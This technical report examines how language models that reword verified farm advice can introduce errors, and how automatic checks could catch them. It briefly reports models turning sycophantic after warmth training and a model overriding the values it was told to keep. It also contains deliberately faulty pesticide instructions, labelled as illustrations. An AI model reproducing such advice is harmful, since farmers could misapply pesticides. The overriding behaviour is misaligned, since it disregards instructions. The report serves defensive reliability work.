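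A list of facts contains no referrals or friendly explanation, so almost any conversational rewrite should score higher. The rise to 4.10 could come from clearer presentation of the supplied precautions or from precautions the model invented, and the score doesn't show which. Gemma may even lead because it adds more than the other two models. Comparing the facts before and after stitching would have settled the question. Singh and colleagues could also have tested the original list with a fixed safety notice at the end, which might have achieved much of the same gain without a second model.

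### Does a warm tone make a model less accurate?

The stitching prompt requires a warm tone, and some research suggests that warmth itself causes errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style and fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. They report that the fine-tuned models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals.

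Those figures are well above the average increase in error rate on ordinary questions, which was 7.4 points in the final version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). The average increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. To check whether fine-tuning alone was responsible, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same responses. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, which suggests that the warm style caused the extra errors.

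Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They built a larger training set from the same collection of conversations and included a version with the original responses. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three small models lost after training on the original or the warm responses.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: original / warm | Qwen3 8B: original / warm | DeepSeek-R1: original / warm |
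|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 2 / 6 | 5 / 9 | 14 / 5 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 9 / 9 | 9 / 6 | 3 / 2 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 10 / 9 |

The average loss across these nine comparisons was 6.3 points with the original responses and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. Their explanation is convincing for their models, but it doesn't explain why cold training did so little harm in the earlier study. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that comparison on much larger models, with about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any fine-tuning, while warmth may do additional harm in large ones. Neither team tested both the cold and the unaltered responses on the same models, so the question remains open.

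Digital Green sets the tone with a prompt and does not fine-tune its stitching models, so experiments with prompts are more relevant than those with fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts had weaker and less consistent effects than warm training, although accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. The same prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o Mini did best on general knowledge with a prompt that called for warmth about feelings and directness about facts. A stitching prompt could similarly ask for a friendly greeting and a plainly stated dose.

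In all these tests, models had to find the answer themselves, whereas a stitching model is given it, so much of the measured loss may not apply to stitching. The closest parallel is the step in which GPT-4o rewrote existing responses to create the warm training data. The prompt, which Ibrahim and colleagues print in full, told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail and keep additions minimal, so that the new response wasn't much longer. Digital Green's 150-word minimum instead encourages additions. The team compared 50 of the warm versions with the originals but didn't publish a count of errors. Even if all 50 were correct, as many as 6% of the rest could have contained mistakes.

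The findings about emotion and wrong beliefs are the most likely to apply to stitching models, because a model that receives the farmer's whole question also receives the worries and mistakes in it. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis support instead of answering. A frightened farmer could get sympathy and a referral instead of the dose. Digital Green could test for this by giving its stitching models the verified dose of 0.5 ml and a message from a desperate farmer who is sure the right dose is 5 ml.

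## How rephrasing turns correct facts into wrong advice

A stitching model that receives the right dose can still give a farmer wrong advice without changing the dose. The table below sorts rewriting errors into six kinds. The verified facts are adapted from examples published by Singh and colleagues. The faulty versions are illustrations, not real model output.

| Error | Verified fact | Faulty version |
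|---|---|---|
| Added claim | For brown planthopper in rice, spray imidacloprid 17.8 SL at 0.5 ml per litre of water. | For brown planthopper in rice, spray imidacloprid 17.8 SL at 0.5 ml per litre of water. It will not harm bees. |
| Dropped condition or warning | Spray dimethoate 30% EC on mustard when there are more than 50 aphids per plant. | Spray dimethoate 30% EC on mustard when there are aphids. |
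| Changed number or unit | Apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. | Apply 60 kg of urea per acre 21 days after transplanting rice. |
| Reversed or misattached relation | For aphids in mustard, use dimethoate 30% EC at 2 ml per litre, or neem oil at 5 ml per litre if the attack is mild. | For aphids in mustard, use dimethoate 30% EC at 5 ml per litre, or neem oil at 2 ml per litre if the attack is mild. |
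| Changed certainty or scope | If rice leaves are still yellow 7 days after a dose of urea, the plants may lack iron. | If rice leaves are still yellow 7 days after a dose of urea, the plants lack iron. |
| True facts joined into a false whole | Imidacloprid kills planthoppers. Do not harvest rice within 14 days of spraying. | Wait 14 days after spraying before you harvest, so that the imidacloprid can kill the planthoppers. |

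A hectare is about 2.5 acres, so giving the per-hectare urea dose as a per-acre dose multiplies it by about 2.5, even though the number stays the same. In the faulty harvest advice, both facts are correct but the link between them is false. The wait is actually meant to let pesticide residue on the crop decline, but a farmer who reads the advice and finds the insects dead after three days could reasonably conclude that the rice is ready to harvest.

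The kinds overlap. Dropping "may" removes a word and also changes the certainty of the advice.

### How often models misstate the facts they receive

In September 2026, Kochelka and colleagues measured how faithfully nine open models put facts into words. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Slovakia, number of ministries, 15". The team built 2,847 sets of one to nine such facts from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local matters. About a third of the sets were true. In the rest, the team replaced names and values with real but wrong ones or with invented ones.

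Each model wrote out every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. The prompt banned additions, omissions and changed numbers, much as Digital Green's stitching prompt does. Kimi K3, a large language model, then scored all 102,492 outputs from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts. The table gives the average scores. "Matching" means the output was in the language of the country the facts were about, and "non-matching" means a model wrote about Czech facts in Slovak or Slovak facts in Czech.

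| Models | English | Czech or Slovak, matching | Czech or Slovak, non-matching | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion weights) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small (under about 4 billion weights) | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

Under the scoring rules, one wrong value in an otherwise correct output lowers the score by one point, from 5 to 4, so a reply that gives ten times the right dose could still score 4. A model that averaged 4.90 could have made such an error in one of every ten outputs.

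Kimi also recorded the kinds of error in each output. The next table shows the share of outputs with each kind, alongside an example from one of the nine models. The shares are ranges because Kochelka and colleagues report separate figures for facts that the model itself had classed as true, altered or invented.

| Error | Supplied fact | Model's version | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
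| Missing information | Foundation stone of the National Theatre in Prague: 1 January 1868 | The date of the foundation stone, with no mention of the theatre | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Unsupported information | Austria's short name is PIENAP (an invented name) | Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is in the heart of Europe | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Reversed relation | Ferdinand d'Este voices Rákosníček | Rákosníček voices Ferdinand d'Este | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
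| Wrong relation | Ľubomír Lisý's field is neurology | Ľubomír Lisý is a neurologist | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Wrong name or value | Slovakia has 15 ministries | Slovenia has 15 ministries | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |
| Wrong language or format | Two facts about the Vysočina region, for an English sentence | A correct sentence in Czech | 0.6–0.8% | 20.6–34.6% |

The neurologist example shows how strict the marking was. Most readers would accept that sentence, but a similar slip in farm advice could change "regulators approve this product for rice" to "agronomists recommend this product for rice".

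The rates also depend heavily on which model judges the outputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large model, flagged unsupported information in 11.1% of the English outputs, while Kimi flagged it in 3.1%. For languages other than Upper Sorbian, Kimi flagged three to four times as many omissions as DeepSeek. The gap between large and small models is much more reliable than any single percentage in the table.

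This test leaves out some of the riskiest parts of advice, because a fact with only a subject, a relation and an object rarely includes "may", "only if" or "unless". The large models' near-perfect scores are good evidence that they can carry over names and values, but little evidence of how well they preserve conditions and doubts.

### Small models, long lists and local languages

The small models scored lower when they had more facts to write out. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 3.69 with one fact and 3.25 with four to nine. Gemma 4 E4B, a later model in the same family as Digital Green's best-rated stitching model, fell from 4.67 to 4.21. The large model gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 4.95. The average across all nine models fell from 4.53 to 4.36.

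Part of the decline reflects length, because the judge scored each output as a whole. But farmers also receive whole replies. Digital Green's expert answers average about nine facts, as many as the longest sets in this test, and one farming fact can contain several of the three-part facts that Kochelka and colleagues used. The planthopper dose, for example, links a product, a strength, a quantity and a pest.

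The small models' score of 1.43 in Upper Sorbian mostly reflects a failure to write the language, so it doesn't mean that they altered nearly every fact. Under the scoring rules, an output scored 1 if it was mainly in another language or left the data in its original format. Kimi found such a fault in 36.2% of Upper Sorbian outputs and 0.1% of English ones. The people who checked the judge's work didn't speak Upper Sorbian and relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak.

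A farm service could automatically detect a reply in the wrong language and send the approved record instead. The small models' results in Czech and Slovak are more worrying because those outputs usually looked normal. The small models scored about a quarter of a point lower in these languages than in English, while the large models lost almost nothing.

Large models also stated the facts accurately in Upper Sorbian when their writing was poor. They averaged 4.85 for faithfulness and only 3.53 for fluency. A farmer might find such a reply clumsy, but it would probably contain the right dose.

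Digital Green tested only small models as stitching layers. That may be reasonable for short replies in English, and also in Hindi, which has far more speakers and text than Upper Sorbian. For less common languages, these results support using a large model, or fixed sentences that an expert has approved in that language. Machine translation from English would avoid having a small model write in the local language, but it adds another rewrite, which could introduce errors.

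### Do models overwrite facts they disbelieve?

A stitching model has usually been trained on a lot of farming text, so if an agronomist has approved an unusual local dose, the model might replace it with the common one. Kochelka and colleagues designed their altered facts to test for this and expected a clear effect.

On matched sets, outputs from altered facts scored only 0.049 points lower than outputs from true facts, and outputs from invented facts scored only 0.030 points lower. Telling the models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative changed the overall average by only 0.012 points, in the wrong direction.

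In a few outputs, models changed or rejected the data they were given. The team told Llama 4 Scout to preserve every value exactly, but when they gave it a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote the real year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet.

The average may understate the risk for facts that models have learned well. Most of the test concerned obscure local matters, and the models often couldn't distinguish true sets from altered ones. The best model classified 54.2% of the sets correctly, and the small models managed 33% to 36%, about the same as guessing. A model can't reject a false fact if it can't tell that the fact is false. The dose of a widely used insecticide may be among the facts that models have learned well, like the date of a famous battle.

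However, large models remained faithful even to sets they had classed as altered, averaging 4.92 compared with 4.94 for sets they had classed as true. Overwriting therefore seems rare but possible, and placeholders would protect doses from it.

The choice of judge nearly changed the conclusion. The team marked 540 outputs by hand and used them to tune the scoring prompt with DeepSeek as the judge, then marked another 108 to test the result. They measured agreement between the judge's scores and the human ones with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.555 on the first sample but only 0.350 on the second, while Kimi's was 0.71 on both. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the human scores slightly more than Kimi did, but was too expensive to run on the full set.

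In DeepSeek's ratings, the penalty for altered facts was 0.177 points, more than three times the penalty in Kimi's. DeepSeek's ratings also showed large models adding unsupported information to 3.2% of outputs when they believed the facts and 10.7% when they thought the facts were altered. In Kimi's ratings, the rates were 0.6% and 0.7%. Anyone using only DeepSeek's ratings could have concluded that disbelief makes models add information.

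DeepSeek's overall agreement with the human markers would not have exposed the problem, because 80.9% of its scores on the tuning sample were within one point of theirs. Its errors were concentrated in the comparison the study was testing. Kimi had a milder bias of the same kind. It scored outputs from true facts 0.35 points higher than the human markers did, and outputs from altered facts 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is larger than the 0.049-point penalty, so even that penalty may come from the judge.

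A team testing a stitching layer could make the same mistake. A judge that favours familiar claims may mark down a faithful reply that gives an unusual local dose, and the team might then choose a model that writes the usual dose instead.

### Lost doubts and broader claims

Models often make a finding sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

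In one case, the original conclusion was that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama 3.3 70B's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original.

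Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the percentage-point increase in that share in four models' summaries, both when the models were simply asked to summarize and when they were also asked not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
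| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may itself provoke it, but they did not test this. Digital Green's stitching prompt also contains a general instruction to maintain scientific accuracy, and the team shouldn't assume that it helps. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

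The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the summaries that experts wrote of the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves.

These figures overstate the danger to someone seeking advice. The study counted it as an error when a model changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats to "does not", a difference a lay reader would hardly notice. Verified farm advice is already in the present tense and recommends actions, so two of the three tests would mean little there. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and they were asked to summarise, which requires leaving things out. The part of the result that matters for a stitching layer is the loss of limits on who, how much and how long.

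Some plain-language conventions deliberately remove measures of uncertainty. According to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), under Cochrane's editorial guidelines for plain-language summaries, writers should remove confidence intervals and p-values, which express how uncertain a result is, but keep the number of participants. Suppose a treatment cut relapses by 20%, with a plausible range from a 5% increase to a 40% reduction. Without the range, a reader would think the benefit was certain. The writer has to replace the removed figures with words such as "may" or "we are not sure", and anyone who later rewrites the summary has to keep those words.

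### Errors in plain-language medical text

Recent medical studies are closer to the task of stitching retrieved facts into a response than studies of research summaries are, because the rewritten text is meant for practical use. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, GPT-4 revised guidelines to make them clearer. Readability improved slightly on one formula and in expert review, but not on another formula. The model also made unintended changes to a minority of the information, mostly omissions. For a guideline, the small gain in readability does not justify those changes, and the study advises guideline authors not to use such rewrites without careful checking.

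The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* found potentially harmful errors in 10% of the reports simplified by Mixtral-8x22B, 8.3% of those simplified by Llama-3-70b and none of those simplified by GPT-4o. The study gives the example of adding the word "small" to the description of a tumour, which could reassure a patient and lead them to delay treatment.

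Mixed-up details were the main problem in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*. The models summarised reports on an operation that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Four of them hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations involved the wrong side of the body, and another 31% involved the wrong reopened vessel. The study suggests that the models confused these terms because the reports repeat them so often. A list of pesticide facts has a similar structure, with a dose, a crop and a waiting period for each of several products.

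Other results are more encouraging. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* tested patient-friendly reports of heart scans and found few serious errors in a small sample, though one report contained the incorrect inference that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a shared test of systems that rewrite medical abstracts for the public, in which the most fluent systems were generally also among the most factual.

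That test also suggests that errors can become harder to notice as systems improve. Older rule-based programs tended to get the facts right but the grammar wrong, so readers could see there was a problem. Current models make errors in fluent prose, and people who have learned to trust a mostly accurate system are less likely to notice them.

### True facts that mislead together

A reply can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, demonstrated this with people who share a name. They gave models search results for 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach. The biography scores 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports each fact separately,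 even though it describes a person who never existed.

They proposed a stricter measure, D-FActScore. It groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the one real person who fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that person's page:

D-FActScore = facts supported by the page for their group ÷ all facts

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

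| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied more sentences from its sources, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. Copying sentences exactly therefore doesn't prevent a model from mixing up such people. These models are old, and current ones probably do better. But a fact store can cause the same confusion, because manufacturers sell the same insecticide in several strengths. If a model took the dose from one strength and the waiting period from another, both figures would match the store, but the advice could still be wrong.

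Chiang and Lee also describe false links between true facts. For example, Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but joining these facts with "because" makes a false statement. Neither measure checks whether such links are true.

Leaving out conditions can mislead in a similar way. Singh and colleagues' advice on aphids in mustard can serve as an example. The full advice is to spray dimethoate 30% EC at 2 ml per litre when there are more than 50 aphids per plant, to do so in the evening to protect pollinators, and to use neem oil at 5 ml per litre if the attack is mild. A stitching model might shorten it to this:

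> Spray dimethoate 30% EC at 2 ml per litre of water. Neem oil at 5 ml per litre also controls aphids.

Both sentences agree with the verified advice. But a farmer with ten aphids per plant could spray an unnecessary insecticide at midday, while bees are visiting the flowers, or mix the two products in one tank. A safer version puts the conditions first:

> If there are more than 50 aphids per plant, spray dimethoate 30% EC at 2 ml per litre of water, in the evening to protect pollinators. If the attack is mild, use neem oil at 5 ml per litre instead.

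The safer version is almost twice as long, so pressure to shorten a reply also makes it more likely to mislead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, explains that a claim can follow logically from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. The farmer infers that the shortened advice applies to any number of aphids, although neither sentence makes that claim.

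Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how this sort of loss builds up. They divided the facts about moral dilemmas and news stories among several models, which then discussed each case for three rounds. The opening statements contained nearly all the critical facts, meaning those whose omission could change how someone judged the case. By the end of open discussion on the news stories, groups of GPT-4.1 models had lost 67.8% of these facts. The models tended to drop specific details and keep general statements.

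GPT-5 then judged that the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the case in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. Counting only the facts that every model still mentioned raised these figures to 97.2% and 89.8%. Wan and colleagues describe the remaining facts as "individually factual but collectively misleading".

A stitching model doesn't debate with other models, so these rates are far too high to apply to a single rewrite. The complete opening statements are a closer and more reassuring comparison. Repeated rewriting may call for caution, though, because the GPT-4.1 models still lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they went through three rounds without seeing one another's messages. A farm reply may also go through three rewrites if one program stitches it, another translates it and a third shortens it for a text message.

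### Tessa, a vetted chatbot that began to generate answers

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is the clearest public case of generated text causing trouble alongside vetted content. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes the case in detail. Researchers built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version they tested could give only a limited number of prewritten responses.

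In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa went on to suggest losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintaining a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. The report mentions no user harmed by following the advice.

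The dieting advice likely came from a feature that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added in 2022. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, confirmed that the feature used generative AI to answer questions and had produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines earlier in 2023. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* also attributes the advice to the feature. However, Michigan Public cites no system logs that trace Maxwell's conversation to it.

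Tessa had given poor responses before the calorie advice. In October 2022, another specialist complained that it had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Rauws described that text as prewritten, but the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's design denied that her team wrote it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based, because it already used a proprietary algorithm to vary its responses. When one user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their "great qualities". Generative AI is therefore the best explanation for the calorie advice, but not for all of Tessa's failures.

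Tessa's new feature wrote its own answers instead of paraphrasing approved ones. The case is therefore evidence about added claims, but it is of little use for judging how safely a model can reword a fact. It also shows that advice suited to many adults can be dangerous for the people a service is meant to help. There is the same kind of risk when a model adds a common farming tip to a verified fact.

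NEDA and Cass still disagree about who approved the change. NEDA says Cass never told it about the feature, while Rauws says the contract covered it. A farm service could easily end up in the same position, because engineers can replace a stitching model without touching the fact store. An agronomist would still have approved every fact, but might never have seen a reply from the new model. The experts who approve the facts should therefore also have to approve any change to the model that rewrites them.

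## Checking the rewritten answer before the user sees it

Experts approve a new stitching model but don't review each reply it later writes. An automatic check can compare each reply with the retrieved facts just before the system sends it. Singh and colleagues use contradiction rules to evaluate models, and similar rules could check live replies, although Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss subtle contradictions.

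### Checking in both directions

Let F be the facts that the stitching layer received and R its reply. The check has two conditions:

- F ⇒ s for every statement s in R
- R ⇒ f for every required fact f in F

The first condition fails if the model added or changed something, and the second fails if it left something out. Both are needed because an empty reply would pass the first, and a reply that repeated all six planthopper facts and then recommended neem oil would pass the second.

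Ordinary code can check anything that has a single right value. The rest needs an entailment model, a program that judges whether one text follows from another. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, treat contradicted and unsupported claims alike as hallucinations, and this check should reject both. The whole procedure could run as follows:

1. When experts approve a record, they mark the values that must not change: the product and its strength, the crop and pest, every number with its unit, and every prohibition. They also mark the facts that a reply must include.
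2. Once the reply is in its final form, after any translation or shortening, software splits it into statements. It keeps everything that makes a claim, including reasons and referrals.
3. Code finds the marked values in each statement, converts them to common units and compares them with the same fields in the record. "Half a millilitre per litre" and "7.5 ml in a 15-litre tank" both match a dose of 0.5 ml per litre, but 5 ml per litre does not.
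4. An entailment model compares each statement with the supplied facts and rejects any that they do not support. Greetings and expert-approved safety sentences are exempt.
5. The model then works in the other direction, treating the reply as the document and each required fact as the claim.
6. The system sends the reply only if it passes every test.

Step 3 compares matching fields because an answer can take a value from the facts and attach it to the wrong thing. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a faulty answer that gives the birth date of the man who first showed a film as the date of that showing.

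Prohibitions are harder to match exactly. "Do not harvest for 14 days" and "wait at least 14 days before you harvest" mean the same thing, but only one contains "not". Code can compare each prohibition with a list of expert-approved wordings and reject the reply if none matches. This will reject some good paraphrases, but that is better than letting a reversed instruction through.

A yes-or-no verdict in step 5 loses useful detail. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a model to compare an original text with a rewrite and label each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to narrower conditions), retracted or dropped. The model must also quote the shortest passage that expresses the claim or its change. A farm service could use the same labels to detect when "may lack iron" becomes "lack iron", and code could confirm that the quoted passage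 appears in the reply.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a reply contains 9.23 facts, the average in Digital Green's expert answers, and the stitching layer corrupts each fact independently with a probability of 1%. Suppose also that the check catches 80% of corrupted facts and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. These three percentages are assumed for illustration.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of replies |
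|---|---|---|
| At least one corrupted fact | 1 − 0.99^9.23 | 8.9% |
| At least one corrupted fact that the check misses | 1 − 0.998^9.23 | 1.8% |
| Sent back, if every fact is sound | 1 − 0.98^9.23 | 17.0% |
| Sent back for any reason | 1 − 0.9722^9.23 | 22.9% |

The last row combines correct and false alarms, which together affect 2.78% of facts. Out of 100,000 replies, the check would reduce the number with an undetected error from 8,900 to 1,800. It would send back about 23,000 replies, roughly two thirds of them with no error.

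If errors cluster in the same replies, as they did in Jung and colleagues' tests, fewer farmers receive a bad reply. In the extreme case, 1% of replies would have every fact wrong and the rest would have no errors. The check would then have about nine chances to catch each bad reply.

Recurring errors are more troubling. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model garbles the same one fact in a hundred every time. Every farmer who needed that fact would then get a faulty reply, and asking the model to try again would not help.

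The check loses most of its value if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reply. Two independent checks that each caught 80% of errors would leave an undetected error in only about 0.4% of replies. If the second check missed exactly the same errors as the first, the rate would be 1.8%, the same as with one check. A model that changes "cooler hours" to "early morning" because it treats them as equivalent will probably also accept the change when it checks the reply. The entailment model should therefore differ from the stitching model. Comparing numbers in code helps partly because code fails in different ways from a model.

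### How well current checkers perform

HalluGuard is a small open model with four billion weights that judges whether a document supports a claim and writes a justification. Bergeron and colleagues trained it on claims that a larger model wrote, half of them supported. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, 11 sets of claims that people have checked against documents. Of these, RAGTruth comes closest to testing a stitching layer. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), RAGTruth covers question answering, summaries and texts written from data, and its labels distinguish obvious from subtle errors.

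The scores measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of sound claims passed. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | RAGTruth | Average of all 11 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 85.9% | 77.6% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1% | 77.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| HalluGuard 4B | 84.0% | 75.7% |
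| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9% | 50.3% |

The imaginary checker in the previous section would score 89%, better than any of these. Two checkers can both score 84% and behave very differently. One that caught 84% of bad claims and passed 84% of sound ones would send back 80% of flawless nine-fact replies. One that caught 70% and passed 98% would send back only 17% of them, but it would leave an undetected error in 2.7% of all replies, compared with 1.8% for the first. A team choosing a checker needs to measure, on its own replies, both the share of bad claims it catches and the share of sound claims it passes.

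The average also hides weak results on ExpertQA, a set based on specialists' questions, where no checker in the comparison scored above 61%. Farm advice may be easier to check because the verified facts are short and direct, but nobody has published a test of these checkers on pesticide replies. Bergeron and colleagues also used only English documents to build HalluGuard's training data, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would check replies in Hindi or Swahili.

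Newer results use AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) scored 0.788 on RAGTruth when asked a general question about hallucination and 0.880 when asked specifically about faithfulness to the source. On its hardest set, drawn from LLM-AggreFact, it scored 0.755. In one RAGTruth case, the judge model missed an invented death toll of 224. A program that checked every number in the output against the source would have caught that error.

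Geissler and colleagues checked answers without using a second language model. As Llama 3 8B wrote an answer, they measured its attention to each retrieved passage relative to its own earlier words. A simple classifier used those measurements to predict whether the answer was consistent with the reference. They report detecting inconsistent answers with a chance of up to 77%, but they evaluated the classifier by AUROC, so the 77% may be a ranking score and not the share of errors caught. The method gives one score for the whole answer, so it cannot locate an error such as a wrong dose. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely provide.

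### When rewording changes the verdict

A reliable checker would give the same verdict on two sentences with the same meaning. Wu, Ho and colleagues tested this in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (October 2026). They had 11 open models decide whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim, and told another model to reword the claims without altering the facts.

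Rewording flipped between 2.4% and 16.8% of verdicts, depending on the model, the kind of rewording and whether the evidence supported the claim. Overall accuracy mostly held, so the number of verdicts that became correct must have roughly matched the number that became wrong. Stable overall accuracy doesn't protect a farmer whose reply gets one of the wrong verdicts. If 5% of verdicts depended on wording, independently of one another, about 37% of nine-fact replies would contain at least one such verdict.

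Cautious wording had the most consistent effect. It made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, raising the average probability of acceptance by 2 to 9 percentage points. A stitching layer that softens its advice could therefore make its own errors harder to detect.

These figures probably overstate the problem for text. The evidence consisted of images, and the models' answers vary between runs even with the same wording. Some rewrites also changed the meaning. Human annotators found it preserved in only 81.8% of their judgments. Their guidelines counted adding "approximately" to a number as a change in meaning, which is a sensible rule for doses.

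One possible remedy is to check several paraphrases of each statement. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines scores across paraphrases and reports more robust results in a preliminary test on single claims. It leaves long answers to future work. A farm service could fail any statement whose verdict changed between paraphrases, but it would pay for the extra checks and have more false alarms.

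### Removing doubtful claims to get a guarantee

No checker in these tests is accurate enough for a team to rely on its verdicts alone. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn an imperfect score into a limit on the error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to decide which claims to remove from an answer:

1. A model answers n questions. Software splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
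2. People label each claim as right or wrong.
3. For each answer i, software finds rᵢ, the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is right and stays right if the cut-off rises.
4. It sorts these values and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off for new answers, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the tolerated share of answers with an error.

Suppose a team has 99 labelled answers and tolerates errors in 10% of new ones, so k is 90. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its r is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th value, in which case every claim left in the answer is right. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the cut-off will then remove many true claims. Stricter limits require more labelled answers, with at least 999 required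 to tolerate one bad answer in a thousand.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. On short biographies, filtering out low-scoring claims removed about half of the claims and raised the share of answers with no false claim from under a third to about 80%. On ordinary search questions, it removed about a quarter of the claims and raised the share from 78% to 93%. Their best practical scoring method counted how often each claim recurred in five further answers to the same question, so each reply would need five extra model calls.

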